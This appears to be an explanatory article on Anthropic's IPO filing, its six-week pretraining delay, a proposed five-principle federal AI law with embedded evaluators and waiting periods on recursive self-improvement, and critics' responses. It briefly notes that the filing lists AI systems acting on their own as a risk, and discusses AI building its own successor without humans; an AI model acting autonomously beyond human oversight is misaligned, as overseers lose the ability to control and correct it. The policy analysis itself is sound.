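None of this has delayed a launch so far. Fable 5.2 went on sale four days after METR published its reports. METR had not asked Anthropic to wait and had found the risk from the July models to be low, so the launch did not go against its advice. But Anthropic could have gone ahead even if METR had objected, because there is still no government penalty for ignoring evaluators, as Karpf complained in September.

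### What Anthropic told investors

In the S-1, Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect a slowdown. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not pace frontier development alone, because it believed the rest of the plan had to apply to the whole industry.

He also concluded that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. That is hard to reconcile with the September essay, in which Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

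Amodei might reply that there are many degrees of self-improvement. In his November essay he described a range from AI making calculations on chips more efficient to AI building its own successor with no human involved. He considers only the last of these, which he calls "full" self-improvement, too dangerous for any company to attempt. Anthropic could therefore automate a great deal of its research and still oppose full self-improvement. But if its business depends on getting close to full self-improvement, it will have a strong incentive to decide that it has not got there yet.

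Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so in that respect it is a better guide to a company's plans than an essay. But it has its own biases, because lawyers list every risk they can think of and executives want the business to sound attractive. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reported that the listed risks ranged from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger from AI and how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety.

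### The six-week delay

Five weeks after Anthropic published the S-1, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had, on its own, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Amodei wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

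Some news reports described this as a pause in releases, including *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) was closer to Amodei's own account of the delay. The difference matters because Anthropic could still improve and sell models it has already pretrained, and customers might not notice a gap for months.

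Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also more than half the usual gap of about 72 days between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos launches. But outsiders cannot easily tell what Anthropic gave up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have moved its computers to the later stages anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably reveal it if that were so. METR's team should also be able to find out, if Anthropic lets it publish the answer.

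The staff changes may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay. Amodei wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on safety and security indefinitely, and that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people are expensive and hard to replace, and moving them takes them away from making Claude more capable.

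Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, though critics of the IPO might have expected the company's first public act of restraint as a listed company to lower its share price. The rise may have had other causes, such as rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

Amodei did not say when Anthropic decided on the delay. He announced it eleven days after the shares began trading, so it is unclear whether the company had already decided when it sold them.

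### Five principles for a law

Most of the November essay is about legislation. Amodei wants a federal law based on five principles, and he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a way to start following them. The table compares the principles with the steps.

| Principle | What the law would do | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
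| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outside groups | Lets outside groups test models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Make every frontier company give outsiders roughly employee-like access | Gave METR this access in October |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Bar a much more capable model from helping to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days at first | Will try a 14-day wait |
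| Pacing the frontier | Block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

The law would let the government stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it, so it would also cover unreleased models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

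The proposed waiting period would affect Anthropic much more than the 14 days it has chosen for itself. Its Fable and Mythos models have come out about 72 days apart. If each counted as a major advance, a 14-day wait would give researchers about 58 days with the newest model before the next one arrived, and a 60-day wait would give them about 12. With a 90-day wait, they would always be at least one model behind. These figures are rough because Anthropic finishes training a model some time before it goes on sale.

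### Is it enough?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, said the essay went in the right direction but "not far enough". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each step would gain.

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
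|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that a company keeps applying the wait to each improvement as AI speeds up its own development. By contrast, Lifland's model predicts that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is smaller because the delay happens only once, while the waiting period applies to every new model. Anthropic's researchers can also keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when training begins.

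So the six-week measure that made the headlines probably slows AI down less than the 14-day experiment. The six weeks could still improve safety, because if Anthropic secures its weights properly in that time, the next model would be harder to steal, however soon it arrives.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly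 because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei's fifth principle depends on someone judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap requires less judgment, which is an advantage while nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. But it would hold back careful and careless companies equally, so companies would have less to gain from improving their safeguards.

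Amodei argues that Anthropic should stay at the frontier because a leading company can raise everyone else's standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He argues that a company has more of this influence when it leads, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

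There is some evidence for this. On the day Amodei promised to give evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic and other companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Mowshowitz is not persuaded that this justifies racing. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees limited benefit in getting other companies to match them while everyone builds more powerful AI. He also says a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent. Altman's promise on evaluators supports this point, because it came nine days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, when investors were worried that Anthropic was losing its lead.
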